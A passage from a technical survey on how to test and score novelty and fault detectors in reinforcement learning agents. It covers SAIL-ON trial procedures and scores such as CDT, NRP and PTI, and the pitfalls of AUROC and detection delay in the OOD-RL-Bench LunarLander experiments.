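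A large number of possible action sequences doesn't necessarily make a task hard. In a simplified PolyCraft example, an agent has to walk 12 steps to a tree and break it, with 43 possible actions at each step. Only 792 of the 43¹³ possible sequences succeed, or about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸. Random play has practically no chance of success, but the task is trivial for a program that can already walk towards a tree.

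The closest thing to a test on a novelty is a version of CartPole with gravity raised from 9.8 to 250 m/s². According to Doctor and colleagues, this roughly halves the average performance of a deep Q-network. The complexity measures changed much less:

| Measure | Normal gravity | Raised gravity | Three-dimensional CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of action sequences that succeed | 0.1171 | 0.1118 | 0.054 |
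| Gini index of trained agents' performance | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.026 |
| Entropy of the observations | 20.6 | 17.6 | 100.0 |

The state count doesn't change, because the cart and pole can still have the same positions and velocities. The share of successful sequences falls by only about 5%. A tester who relied on these numbers would expect the change in gravity to have little effect on performance.

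The two sparsity measures also disagree about the three-dimensional version. Its share of successful sequences is lower, so the task is sparser by that measure. Its Gini index, which measures how unevenly a quantity is distributed, is also lower, but this means a more even distribution and therefore a *less* sparse task. Doctor and colleagues calculated the index from about 1,400 agents for each version, all trained for 100,000 steps. They treat the two results as consistent because both numbers are lower.

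An agent-based measure looks more promising. It is the size of network needed to reach a given performance when trained at one gravity and tested at another. Larger increases in gravity generally required networks with more layers, while decreases had less effect. But this shows how well a fixed policy withstands the change, so it is closer to a measure of harm to performance than of detection or adaptation. It also requires training many agents, which removes most of the advantage of predicting difficulty.

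Dimensionality would not help grade the difficulty of a novelty like the blue key, which can leave the number of states, the available actions and the length of the best solution unchanged.

### Predicting difficulty within one domain

Narrower measures have had more success. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for calculating how hard different novelties in Angry Birds should be to detect. It uses qualitative physics, a way of reasoning about the general behaviour of objects without exact numerical values. The calculated difficulties broadly agreed with the results of human players, though the same values might not fit a detector that only monitors the agent's pass rate.

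*Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022) instead predicts how hard a familiar task becomes after a novelty by comparing the possible solutions before and after it. A novelty that removes most of the working solutions should be harder to handle than one that leaves most intact. In the paper's tests, the average pass rate of agents that could adapt fell as the predicted difficulty rose. This average can still hide large differences between agents, and the measure does not predict how soon an agent would notice the novelty.

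These results slightly qualify the conclusion that Holder and colleagues drew from SAIL-ON as a whole. They write that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, because no clear set of variables determines it, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities. Difficulty seems predictable within one well-understood domain, at least on average. But nobody has yet shown that a single scale works across domains, or that it can predict novelty detection by a reinforcement learner.

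### Grading without a universal scale

A tester can still report the three difficulties separately. Running the old policy unchanged in the new environment measures the harm. Letting a copy of the agent continue learning there measures how much practice the agent needs to recover. The detector's scores and alarms, collected while the policy is frozen, measure how hard the novelty is to notice. The tester might then record a novelty as "reward down 60%, recovered after 300 episodes, detected in 18 of 20 trials", which is more informative than labeling it "hard".

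Where a fault has a severity setting, the tester should vary it and record the harm at each level. Different faults can then be compared more fairly by matching them on how much they harm the same policy. For example, the tester could find the amount of sensor noise and the change in gravity that each reduce the frozen policy's reward by 25%, then compare how well the detector finds them. Harmless and helpful novelties need their own group because they don't reduce reward and so can't be matched this way.

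Grading difficulty also requires several agents, preferably with different training and exploration habits. If all of them miss a novelty, it is probably hard to notice in that environment. If only one misses it, the cause is more likely that agent's behaviour or detector. Expert labels can still help a tester choose a varied set of novelties if the experts say which kind of difficulty they mean and record their labels before seeing any results.

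## Running and scoring whole trials

A result such as "detected in 18 of 20 trials" depends partly on how the tester arranged the trials. If the novelty starts after 100 instances instead of 10, the same detector has ten times as many chances to raise a false alarm first. SAIL-ON developed a standard procedure and scores for such trials. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) explains much of the reasoning behind them.

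### The procedure

Holder and colleagues describe essentially the same procedure as Pinto and colleagues:

1. Before the trial, the agent learns from normal instances. The tester also prepares a baseline, a strong agent for the normal task that has no means of handling novelty.
2. The trial begins with normal instances. Each agent attempts each instance once, in a fixed order, and the tester records its performance. After every instance, the agent being tested also reports a probability that the world has changed. A probability above the agent's chosen threshold counts as an alarm.
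3. At the onset, the tester switches to novel instances without telling either agent. Every later instance contains the same novelty.
4. The trial continues for a number of novel instances that the agent doesn't know in advance.
5. The tester resets the agent to its state before the trial, then runs another trial with a different onset.

The tester has to reset the agent after each trial, or the novelty will no longer be new to it in the second trial. For a reinforcement learner, this means restoring the network's weights, any stored experience, and the detector's running totals.

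Pinto and colleagues tested two Angry Birds agents on 18 novelties, with 50 trials per novelty. Each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 novel ones, so each agent played roughly 100,000 levels. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) applied the SAIL-ON procedure to a program that recognises people's activities from sensors in their homes. Each trial lasted 200 days, and the novelty began at a random point between days 30 and 50.

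For judging a detector in a reinforcement learning agent, a better baseline than a frozen agent would be the same agent, still training, with the detector removed. Balloch and colleagues' agent recovered from the key change just by continuing to train, so comparing a training agent with a frozen baseline may mostly measure the benefit of further training.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, written for image and video tasks, also separates detection from adaptation by defining two conditions. In "system detection", the agent must find the onset of novelty itself, while in "given detection", the tester tells it where the novelty begins. If an agent wins 45% of novel games under system detection and 55% under given detection, late or missed detection accounts for about 10 percentage points of its losses.

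### Separating the teams

SAIL-ON's firewall separated the people who designed novelties from those who built agents. The program's call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), also provided for a government team to check the agents independently. DARPA wanted novelties that neither the agents nor their developers could easily predict, and it preferred generators with unpredictable output to a long list of prepared changes.

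Knowing the novelty in advance can affect the result even if the designer doesn't cheat. Someone who knows that the keys will change in the key world might naturally build a detector that checks for failed toggles. The detector would then do well on this novelty, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it detects changes its designer had not expected. SAIL-ON also used several domains, which made an agent built around one game less useful.

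Holder and colleagues acknowledge that peer reviewers have difficulty verifying results when the novelties and the methods for generating them are hidden, but they consider the separation essential. The unexplained win rates in the earlier Monopoly results are one example of this difficulty.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the novelties after the test, but testing later agents then requires new ones. In the smart-home study, the agent's developers learned what the novelties were only after the evaluation, and the paper then described them. Evaluators could also publish a cryptographic hash of the novelty files before the test. Reviewers could later use this short code, which is calculated from the files, to confirm that nobody had changed them.

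### Scoring detection

A trial counts as a correctly detected trial (CDT) if the agent raises its first alarm after the onset, a false positive if it raises an alarm before the onset, and a miss if it never raises one. SAIL-ON's main detection score, also called CDT, is the fraction of all trials that are correctly detected. The program reported the share of false-positive trials separately.

Detection delay at this level is the number of novel instances that pass before the alarm, averaged over the correctly detected trials. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* gives the delay as "N/A" if there are no such trials. An alarm on the first novel instance has a delay of 0 under this definition, but Gamage and colleagues count it as 1, so testers should check the convention before comparing results.

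Pinto and colleagues argue that ordinary classification scores don't suit these trials. Accuracy, for example, scores each instance separately. In a trial with 15 normal and 100 novel instances, a detector that raised an alarm on every instance would have an accuracy of 87% and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.93. But its CDT would be zero, because every trial would start with a false alarm.

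One of their real results shows a milder version of this problem. An agent had an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 score of 0.96 on a novelty but raised a false alarm in 16% of trials. Pinto and colleagues also argue that the number of false alarms before the onset shouldn't matter, since one is enough to make the agent respond to a change that hasn't happened.

CDT assumes that an alarm stays on. The other agent, Agent B, correctly detected one novelty in 54% of trials, after an average of 53 novel levels. Its recall was only 0.04, so it flagged about 4 of the 100 novel levels per trial, or 7 per correctly detected trial. If the alarms had stayed on, it would have flagged about 47 levels in each of those trials. The agent therefore seems to have withdrawn most of its alarms. For such cases, Pinto and colleagues suggest a stricter score that counts a trial only if the alarm continues to the end.

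### How the onset affects CDT

The numbers of normal and novel instances both affect CDT, although neither appears in its formula and Pinto and colleagues describe CDT as independent of them. The calculations below assume that the chance of a first alarm is the same at each instance and doesn't depend on earlier ones.

If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each normal instance, it gets through 50 of them without a false alarm in about 61% of trials, as in the Procgen example. The other 39% of trials each contain at least one false alarm, so the detector's CDT could not exceed 61% even if it always detected the novelty immediately.

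A detector could ignore its input and raise an alarm at random, with probability 0.0138 per instance. It would have about a 50% chance of staying silent over 50 normal instances and about a 50% chance of raising an alarm over the next 50, so its CDT would be about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Moving the onset within a trial of 100 instances changes both results:

| Normal instances | Novel instances | Trials spoiled at a 1% false-alarm rate | CDT of the random detector |
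|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 62% |
| 50 | 50 | 39% | 25% |
| 90 | 10 | 60% | 4% |

These figures are calculations, not experimental results. False alarms from a real detector often come in groups, for example because one unusual level layout affects several readings. For the same average number of false alarms, grouped alarms usually spoil fewer trials than the table shows.

Pinto and colleagues used a schedule that favours random alarms, because it has few normal levels and many novel ones. A detector that raised an alarm with a probability of about 2% per level would get a CDT of about 64%. Agent B scored lower on two of the novelties, with 54% and 60%, but it had no false-positive trials on either, while the random detector would have false positives in about 26% of trials. Agent B was clearly doing better than guessing, which CDT alone would not show.

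A detector could do even better by counting levels. No trial had more than 20 normal levels, so a detector that always raised its alarm on level 21 would never be early, and its CDT would be 100%. If every number of normal levels from 10 to 20 were equally likely, its average delay would be 5. Pinto and colleagues list two novelties on which Agent B also had a CDT of 100%, with delays of 4.3 and 8.3.

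There is no sign that either agent did this, and the procedure hides the number of normal levels from the agent. But Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know a change will occur exactly once, so an agent could safely wait before reporting it. A wider range of onsets would delay detection by counting. Including some trials with no novelty would reveal a detector that relies on counting, because it would raise a false alarm in every one.

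### How missed trials affect delay

Because the average delay includes only correctly detected trials, a detector can look fast by catching only the most obvious cases. Suppose two detectors each have 100 trials with 50 novel instances and never raise a false alarm:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | 90 | 30 |
| Average delay in those trials | 12 | 3 |
| Average delay if each miss counts as 50 | 15.8 | 35.9 |

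Detector B looks four times faster by the usual measure, even though it misses the change in 70 trials. If each miss is counted as a delay of 50 instances, B looks slower than the other detector. Even that count may be too low, since B might have needed far more than 50 instances to detect the change.

Trial length also affects the average delay. The random detector described above would take an average of about 71 novel instances to raise an alarm if the trial never ended. When the trial ends after 50, only alarms raised by then count, so the average delay falls to about 22 even though the detector is no faster. Testers should therefore be careful when comparing delays from trials of different lengths.

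Pinto and colleagues generally prefer an agent with a high CDT and a long delay to one with a low CDT and a short delay, because they think the first has more potential to improve. That may be right for choosing a research direction, but in some applications an alarm after 50 crashes could be nearly useless, even if it comes in every trial.

### Scoring the reaction

SAIL-ON's other scores measure task performance, and they don't use the agent's alarms at all. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) is the agent's performance after the onset divided by the baseline's performance before it:

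NRP = P(agent, after) ÷ P(baseline, before)

Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the onset:

PTI = P(agent, after) ÷ [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)]

Suppose the baseline wins 60% of games before the novelty and 30% afterwards, and the agent wins 45% afterwards. NRP is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, so the agent reached three-quarters of the baseline's normal performance. PTI is 45 ÷ (45 + 30), or 0.60. A PTI of 0.5 would mean the two agents did equally well.

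Holder and colleagues calculate both scores over all novel instances and again over the first 10%. They also calculate PTI over the last 10% and call this score asymptotic PTI (APTI). An agent that starts badly and learns quickly should have a low initial PTI and a higher APTI.

The same names can refer to different calculations in other sources. If the win rates above stay constant throughout the novel part, the published formulas give these results:

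| Source | Name | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder and colleagues | NRP | 45 ÷ 60 | 0.75 |
| Pinto and colleagues | NRP | 45 ÷ (60 + 45) | 0.43 |
| Holder and colleagues | APTI | 45 ÷ (45 + 30) | 0.60 |
| DARPA SAIL-ON | APTI | 45 ÷ 30 | 1.50 |

An NRP of 0.43 from Pinto and colleagues therefore represents the same performance as an NRP of 0.75 from Holder and colleagues. The program's metrics page also defines NRP over the last 100 instances instead of the whole novel part. In a trial with 150 novel instances, this would leave out the first 50, when the agent is most likely to be struggling.

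### When the reaction scores mislead

PTI can be high even when both agents' performance has collapsed. Suppose the baseline falls from winning 60% of games to winning 1%, while the agent wins 3%. PTI is 0.75, higher than in the earlier example, where the agent won 45%, but NRP is only 0.05.

Something similar happened in Pinto and colleagues' experiment. On one novelty, Agent B scored 0.74 on their equivalent of APTI but only 0.12 on their version of NRP. An NRP of 0.12 means the agent scored about 14% of what the baseline scored before the novelty. The agent's score was about the same at the start and end of the novel part, so the baseline must have fallen to about 5% of its earlier performance. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages of ratios from separate trials.

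Pinto and colleagues conclude that Agent B adapted to this novelty. It did better than the baseline, but it may just have been less affected from the start. They also classify the novelty as a "hazard", meaning even the best agents can't reach the baseline's normal performance. An agent at 14% might therefore be close to the best possible result or far below it. To find out, a tester could train another agent in the changed environment from the beginning and use its performance as a reference.

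NRP depends on the novelty too. If a change makes the game easier, an agent can score above 1 without adapting. A strong agent can also get much worse and still score well. If it won 80% of games before the novelty and 60% afterwards, and the baseline won 60% before, its NRP would be 1.0 even though its win rate fell by 20 percentage points.

Negative rewards, which many reinforcement learning tasks use as penalties, cause a more basic problem. Suppose the agent averages −100 after the novelty and the baseline averages −200. The agent did better, but its PTI is −100 ÷ −300, or 0.33, which would normally mean that it did worse. Testers can use a success rate instead, or rescale the rewards so that the worst possible result is zero.

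Averaging ratios from separate trials can give another odd result. For example, if the agent wins 2 of 50 novel games in one trial and the baseline wins none, PTI is 1. If the agent wins 20 of 50 in a second trial and the baseline wins 40, PTI is 0.33. The average of 0.67 suggests that the agent is better, although it won only 22 games in total and the baseline won 40. Adding up the wins before dividing gives a PTI of 0.35.

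### What to report

For each novelty, a tester should report:

- the number of trials, including those with no novelty, and the range of normal and novel instances in each
- the percentages of novelty trials that ended in a correct detection, a false positive or a miss
- the CDT that random alarms and an alarm at a fixed time could achieve on the same schedule
- the median delay in trials without a false positive, with each miss counted as longer than any observed delay
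- the average performance of both agents before and after the onset, along with the formulas used for NRP and PTI.

The median works better than the mean for detection delay because the tester doesn't have to guess how long a missed detection would have taken. If the detector misses the novelty in more than half of the trials, the tester can report that the median delay is longer than the trial.

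Testers should also measure false alarms on a long run of normal instances. Agent B had no false positives in 50 trials, but those trials contained only about 750 normal levels. If false alarms are independent, that result is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4% per level, at the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, false alarms would spoil about a third of trials with 100 normal levels.

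CDT is uncertain when there are few trials. With 50 trials, a CDT of 54% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a difference of 5 or 10 points between two detectors could easily be due to chance.

The most useful thing to publish is the record of every trial, including the onset, the agent's reported probability after each instance, and both agents' performance. Other researchers could then recalculate the scores with their own formulas or thresholds. Evaluators who need to keep the novelties secret can still release these records, which would at least let reviewers check the scoring.

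## Scoring a detector at every time step

Trial-level scores such as CDT depend only on when a detector raises its first alarm. In a control task, a detector produces an anomaly score at every time step, so a tester can also measure how well those scores separate faulty steps from normal ones. OOD-RL-Bench measures this for eight detectors and nine faults in LunarLander. Its results show how a nearly useless detector can get a high score.

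### The four measures

Suppose a detector gives four normal steps the anomaly scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four faulty steps the scores 4, 5, 7 and 8.

- **AUROC** compares every faulty step with every normal one. The faulty step has the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 0.875.
- **The false positive rate at 95% detection** (FPR95) uses the highest threshold that still catches at least 95% of the faulty steps. It is the share of normal steps above that threshold. Here the threshold has to be just below 4 to catch all four faulty steps, and one of the four normal steps is above it, so FPR95 is 25%. A detector that guessed at random would get about 95%.
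- **AUPRC** is the area under a curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against the share of faulty steps caught. A common way to calculate it is to lower the threshold to each faulty score in turn and average the precision at those points. The precisions here are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 0.89.
- **Detection delay** is the number of steps from the onset to the first score above the detector's alarm threshold.

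AUPRC also depends on how much normal data the tester collects. If each normal score in the example occurred ten times, AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same, but AUPRC would fall to 0.63. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that AUROC has the same meaning as a probability whatever the class balance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) says that AUPRC has no clear interpretation. AUPRC is still a useful second measure because it gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores, which are most likely to trigger an alarm.

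AUROC and AUPRC are calculated without an alarm threshold. FPR95 uses one, but the tester sets it from the scores at faulty time steps, which nobody would have before an unforeseen fault. Only the detection delay depends on the threshold the detector would use in practice.

### How OOD-RL-Bench runs a test

Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page lists the eight numbers that the agent observes: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in both directions, its angle, its rotation speed, and whether each leg is touching the ground. Mittag and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on this task for 210,000 steps. It averaged about 230 points per episode, and 200 counts as a solution. They then froze the policy and followed this procedure:

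1. Record 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps, and use them to fit the detectors and set their thresholds.
2. For each fault, record 20 more episodes in which the fault begins at step 166 and lasts until the end.
3. Record a normal version of each of those episodes, starting from the same random seed.
4. Score every step of both versions, calculate the measures for each episode, and average them.

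They injected five of the faults post-hoc, by altering the readings in a finished recording. These were sensor noise, sensor dropout, shuffled readings, delayed readings, and a sudden shift in all readings. The other four needed live injection, in which the simulator applies the fault during flight.

A jammed engine control has to be injected during a live run, because editing a recording does not reproduce its later effects. Suppose the policy turns the engines off at step 200, but the jam keeps the main engine firing. An experimenter could change "off" to "main engine" in a recording, but the craft's later positions would still be those of a craft with its engines off. A detector could then raise an alarm because the recording was physically impossible, and that alarm would not show how the detector handles a real jam. In a live test, the extra thrust changes the craft's path, the policy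 reacts to the new path, and the data include both effects. Changes to the dynamics need live injection for the same reason.

Post-hoc injection is simpler but can be unrealistic for sensor faults. In the delayed-readings test, the recording shows the craft's state from up to ten steps earlier, but the policy flew with up-to-date readings. A policy that received old readings would probably fly worse and give the detectors more evidence. Danesh and Fern avoided this problem by corrupting the readings before they reached the policy.

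### When normal scores drift upward

Danesh and Fern calculated AUROC for each test episode by comparing the scores after the onset with the scores before it, then averaged the results. This comparison confounds novelty with time, because the steps after the onset also come later in the flight. A lander starts high up with a random push and ends near the ground, so its readings change even during a normal episode, and a detector's scores may change with them.

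This badly distorted the result for one of the eight detectors. The Lyapunov detector takes a recent stretch of readings, finds the most similar stretch in the normal data, and measures how quickly the two separate afterwards. Its raw AUROC, averaged over the nine faults, was 0.901. Mittag and colleagues then applied it to normal episodes and labelled every step from 166 onwards as faulty, although no fault had occurred. It still scored 0.812, so most of its apparent performance came from distinguishing late steps from early ones.

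They used two controls for this problem. The null correction works as follows:

1. Calculate the raw AUROC on the faulty episodes, comparing steps after the onset with steps before it.
2. Calculate the same number on normal episodes, with the same steps labelled as faulty. This is the null AUROC.
3. Subtract the null AUROC from the raw one and add 0.5. If the result is below 0 or above 1, use 0 or 1 instead.

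For the Lyapunov detector, this gives 0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5, or about 0.59.

The matched-time comparison replaces the normal data instead:

1. Take the scores from step 166 onwards in the faulty episode.
2. Take the scores from the same steps in the normal episode with the same seed.
3. Calculate AUROC between these two sets, ignoring everything before the onset.

The Lyapunov detector's matched-time AUROC was 0.539, which is close to chance.

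To see how the two controls differ, suppose a detector's anomaly score is the step number divided by 100, and a fault adds 0.2 to every score after its onset.

| Calculation | AUROC with no fault | AUROC with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| After the onset against before it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with the null correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Matched-time comparison | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Each step only against the same step in a normal episode | 0.50 | 1.00 |

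The null correction removes the misleading result but also hides the detector's real response to the fault. This weakness is general because raw AUROC can't exceed 1. A detector with a null AUROC of 0.66, which is typical of this suite, would score only 0.84 after the correction even if it separated faulty steps from normal ones perfectly. Mittag and colleagues sensibly treat the correction as a diagnostic and base their rankings on the matched-time figures.

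Matched-time AUROC still compares a faulty step 200 with a normal step 480 as well as with a normal step 200, so drift later in the episode can hide a small change. But the drift no longer makes a detector look good when there is no fault.

Scores can also fall as a flight goes on. This tended to happen with the density detector, which measures how rare the current readings were in normal episodes. Its null AUROC was 0.376, so a before-and-after comparison would underrate it.

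The matched-time comparison requires repeating an episode exactly up to the onset. According to Gymnasium, version 3 of LunarLander, which Mittag and colleagues used, fixed a bug that made the simulation non-deterministic. With an older version, the two flights might differ before the fault began. After a live fault they will differ because the fault changes the craft's path, and the comparison deliberately includes those consequences.

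### Which faults the detectors found

The table lists the best-ranked detector for each fault, with its matched-time scores and average delay in steps. The longest possible delay is 334 steps.

| Fault | Injection | Best-ranked detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Post-hoc | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Shuffled readings | Post-hoc | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
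| Sensor dropout | Post-hoc | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Post-hoc | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Exaggerated movement | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Stuck engine control | Live | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Gradual drift | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Delayed readings | Post-hoc | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Exaggerated movement when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

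The detectors easily found faults that produced unusual readings or unusual patterns over time. Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one shows a real state the craft was in a moment earlier. PEDM did best on this fault, probably because it takes the action into account and the old readings didn't fit the current actions.

A high AUROC can hide a high false-alarm rate. For the stuck engine control, AUROC is 0.919, but the threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps also flags about half of normal ones. AUROC and AUPRC can also rank faults differently. Exaggerated movement has a slightly higher AUROC than the stuck control but a lower AUPRC (0.883 versus 0.941).

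A good score for the stuck control also doesn't mean that a detector identified the jam. The detectors received the action the policy commanded, not the one the engines carried out, so the density detector responded only to the unusual states that followed.

The lowest score, 0.636, may make PEDM look worse than it is. The fault exaggerates movement only on steps when the main engine fires, but the benchmark labels every step after the onset as faulty. Suppose the main engine fires on 27% of those steps, and a detector scores all of them above every normal step. If the other 73% look normal, AUROC is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64. PEDM's score could therefore come from excellent detection on about a quarter of the steps or from weak detection on all of them. A separate AUROC for the steps when the engine fired would help distinguish the two.

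### Why the best-ranked detector raised its alarms so late

Averaged over all nine faults, PEDM had the best AUROC and the longest delay:

| Detector | What raises the anomaly score | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | The next state differs from the prediction | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Recent readings have unusual statistics | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Density | The readings were rare in normal episodes | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
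| Ensemble disagreement | Several models make different predictions | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | A network can't compress and reconstruct the data well | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The data are far from the normal average, allowing for correlations | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Readings separate quickly from a similar normal stretch | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
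| CUSUM | A running total of errors grows | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

PEDM was slow because of its threshold, which was the highest score it gave to any step in a held-out set of normal data. Suppose its normal scores are usually about 1 but reach 9 once, and a fault raises them to about 3. Nearly every faulty score is higher than nearly every normal one, so AUROC is close to 1, but no faulty score passes the threshold of 9. Most of the other detectors set their thresholds at a high percentile of their normal scores, which a single extreme value affects much less.

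The average delay of 272 steps includes episodes with no alarm, which Mittag and colleagues count as a delay of 334. If all of PEDM's alarms had been immediate, this average would mean that it missed the fault in 81% of episodes. For the fault that depends on the main engine, its average was exactly 334, so it raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

The delays in the table are hard to compare because the detectors don't share a false-alarm rate. The calculation also ignores alarms before the onset, so a detector that raised an alarm at every step would have a delay of zero. A program that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than seven of the eight detectors. Those seven may still be far more useful, since they may raise fewer false alarms. A fairer test would set every threshold to produce the same number of false alarms before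 comparing delays.

A tester might reasonably prefer a detector with a slightly lower AUROC if it raises its alarm much sooner. For exaggerated movement, the time-series detector scored 0.899 and took 27 steps on average to raise its alarm, while PEDM scored 0.927 and took 297.

### False alarms over a whole episode

If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and the steps are independent, about 99% of normal 500-step episodes will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). Under the same assumption, limiting false alarms to 1% of episodes would require a rate of about 1 in 50,000 steps. The benchmark's 30 normal episodes contain at most 15,000 steps, which is too few to confirm a rate that low.

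Steps aren't really independent. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) recorded 10,000 episodes of a simulated running robot and found that rewards were correlated over hundreds of steps. If anomaly scores are correlated in a similar way, false alarms will come in groups. With the same 1% per-step rate but alarms in runs of 25 steps, only about 18% of episodes would contain a false alarm. A tester therefore can't work out how many episodes will be disrupted from the per-step rate alone, and has to count the affected episodes directly.

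Researchers who monitor robots for failed attempts have developed ways to control false alarms per episode. *SAFE* (2025) counts a successful attempt as a false positive if the detector raises an alarm at any time during it. A simple way to limit false positives is to record the highest score in each normal episode and set the threshold from those maximums, as in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026). If the threshold is the highest score in 99 held-out normal episodes, a new normal episode has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, or about 3% with 30 held-out episodes. This limit holds even when the steps within an episode depend on each other, as long as the episodes are interchangeable.

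A single threshold still handles drifting scores badly. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead use one that changes during the episode. *Foresight* (2026) gives a version of the procedure:

1. Using normal episodes, calculate the average score μ_t and the typical spread σ_t at each step t.
2. In each normal episode, find the largest value of (s_t − μ_t) ÷ σ_t, where s_t is the score at step t.
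3. Choose a value q that only a small share of episodes exceed, such as 5%.
4. Raise an alarm when a new score is above μ_t + qσ_t.

In the earlier example, this threshold would rise along with the artificial detector's scores, so the detector could flag the extra 0.2 immediately. The second step matters because it accounts for the whole episode. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also tested a simpler threshold that treats each time step independently, which gave more warnings but also more false alarms.

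*Foresight* chooses the permitted false-alarm rate by maximising accuracy on both successful and failed attempts, but a novelty tester has to set that rate without seeing any faults. Thirty normal episodes are also not many for estimating an average and a spread at each of 500 steps. Greenberg and Mannor got reasonable results with 300 episodes for their method, which detects falling rewards and limits false alarms over a chosen number of episodes.

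### When the delay clock should start

Mittag and colleagues, like Danesh and Fern, count the detection delay from the injection. Zollicoffer and colleagues count it from the first step on which the novelty is observable. In the key world, suppose the keys switch at step 50, the agent reaches the door and tries the yellow key at step 62, and the alarm comes at step 64. The delay is 14 steps if counted from the injection and 2 if counted from the first observable step.

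The count from the injection matters more to someone who relies on the agent, since that person is exposed to the changed environment for all 14 steps. The count from the first evidence is better for comparing detectors because it excludes the time the agent took to reach the door. A benchmark can report both, and the difference between them is the part of the delay that came from the agent's behavior.

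An alarm raised after the injection but before the first evidence should count as a false positive, because the detector had no evidence of any change. If delay is counted from the injection, such an alarm would look like a fast detection. In this example, a detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm per step would have about an 11% chance of raising one during the twelve-step walk.

In a simulator, the tester can find the first evidence by copying the state at each step, running the same action in the normal and altered environments, and recording the first step on which the agent would observe a different result. For the LunarLander fault that depends on the main engine, this would usually be the first time the engine fires after step 166. The method works less well for gradual drift, which begins with differences too small to detect, so the tester would need to choose a minimum difference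 and publish it.

A fault can also end the episode before the detector raises an alarm. Gymnasium ends an episode when the lander crashes, leaves the view or comes to rest. If the lander crashes 40 steps after the fault begins and the detector has raised no alarm, the tester should record a missed detection, not a delay of 40 steps.

### One environment and one policy

These OOD-RL-Bench results all come from a single trained policy in LunarLander, and another policy could give the detectors more or less evidence of the same faults. Each observation is only eight numbers, so the rankings may not carry over to agents that work from images. Mittag and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of their framework, not a comprehensive study of detectors.

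The fixed onset is another limitation. A program that ignored the readings and always raised an alarm at step 166 would have zero delay in every episode, although its matched-time AUROC would be no better than chance.

The framework is designed to let other researchers fill some of these gaps. Detectors work from a standard record of states, actions and rewards, so a tester can add a new detector without changing the rest of the code. A new environment needs code to record episodes in that format, and injecting faults while the simulator runs needs further code specific to that simulator. Fault severity may also need adjusting, because a fault that slightly disturbs a lander could immediately topple a walking robot.

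## Checking what the scores leave out

A detector can have a high CDT and AUROC without helping the agent or the people who rely on it. These scores also don't show whether the detector's designer knew the faults in advance, whether the agent ever encountered them, or how much harm they could do. A tester can check many of these with a few extra runs.

### When detection matters

SAIL-ON's organisers found that agents' performance after a novelty didn't directly depend on detecting it accurately, and that characterising it helped little. An experiment by Balloch is consistent with this. WorldCloner stops learning once its policy is good and starts again only after its detector raises an alarm, for example because the same rule has failed twice in a row. DreamerV2 has no detector and never stopped learning. After the keys changed, DreamerV2 took about 530,000 steps to recover and WorldCloner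 about 980,000. This shows that an agent can recover quickly without a detector, but not that the detector slowed WorldCloner down, because the two agents differ in many other ways.

Detection matters more when the agent should stop. DreamerV2 could fail many times without doing harm because it was acting in a gridworld. Zollicoffer and colleagues give as examples robots near people and agents that work with financial systems, where the agent may need to halt while an operator decides how to retrain it. They object to detectors that wait for the reward to fall, because by then it may be too late to recover. The detector also has to keep up with the agent. Their inequality ran about 500 times as fast as RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times as fast on the DeepMind Control tasks.

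To measure this benefit, a tester can run the same agent with its alarms ignored, with its alarms triggering a halt, and with a halt exactly when the change begins. Suppose a warehouse robot collides in 60 of 100 trials when its alarms are ignored, 45 when they trigger a halt, and 10 when it halts exactly as the change begins. The detector then prevented 15 of the 50 collisions that a perfect one could have prevented. The tester should also count how often the detector halted the robot when nothing had changed.

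### Foreknowledge of the faults

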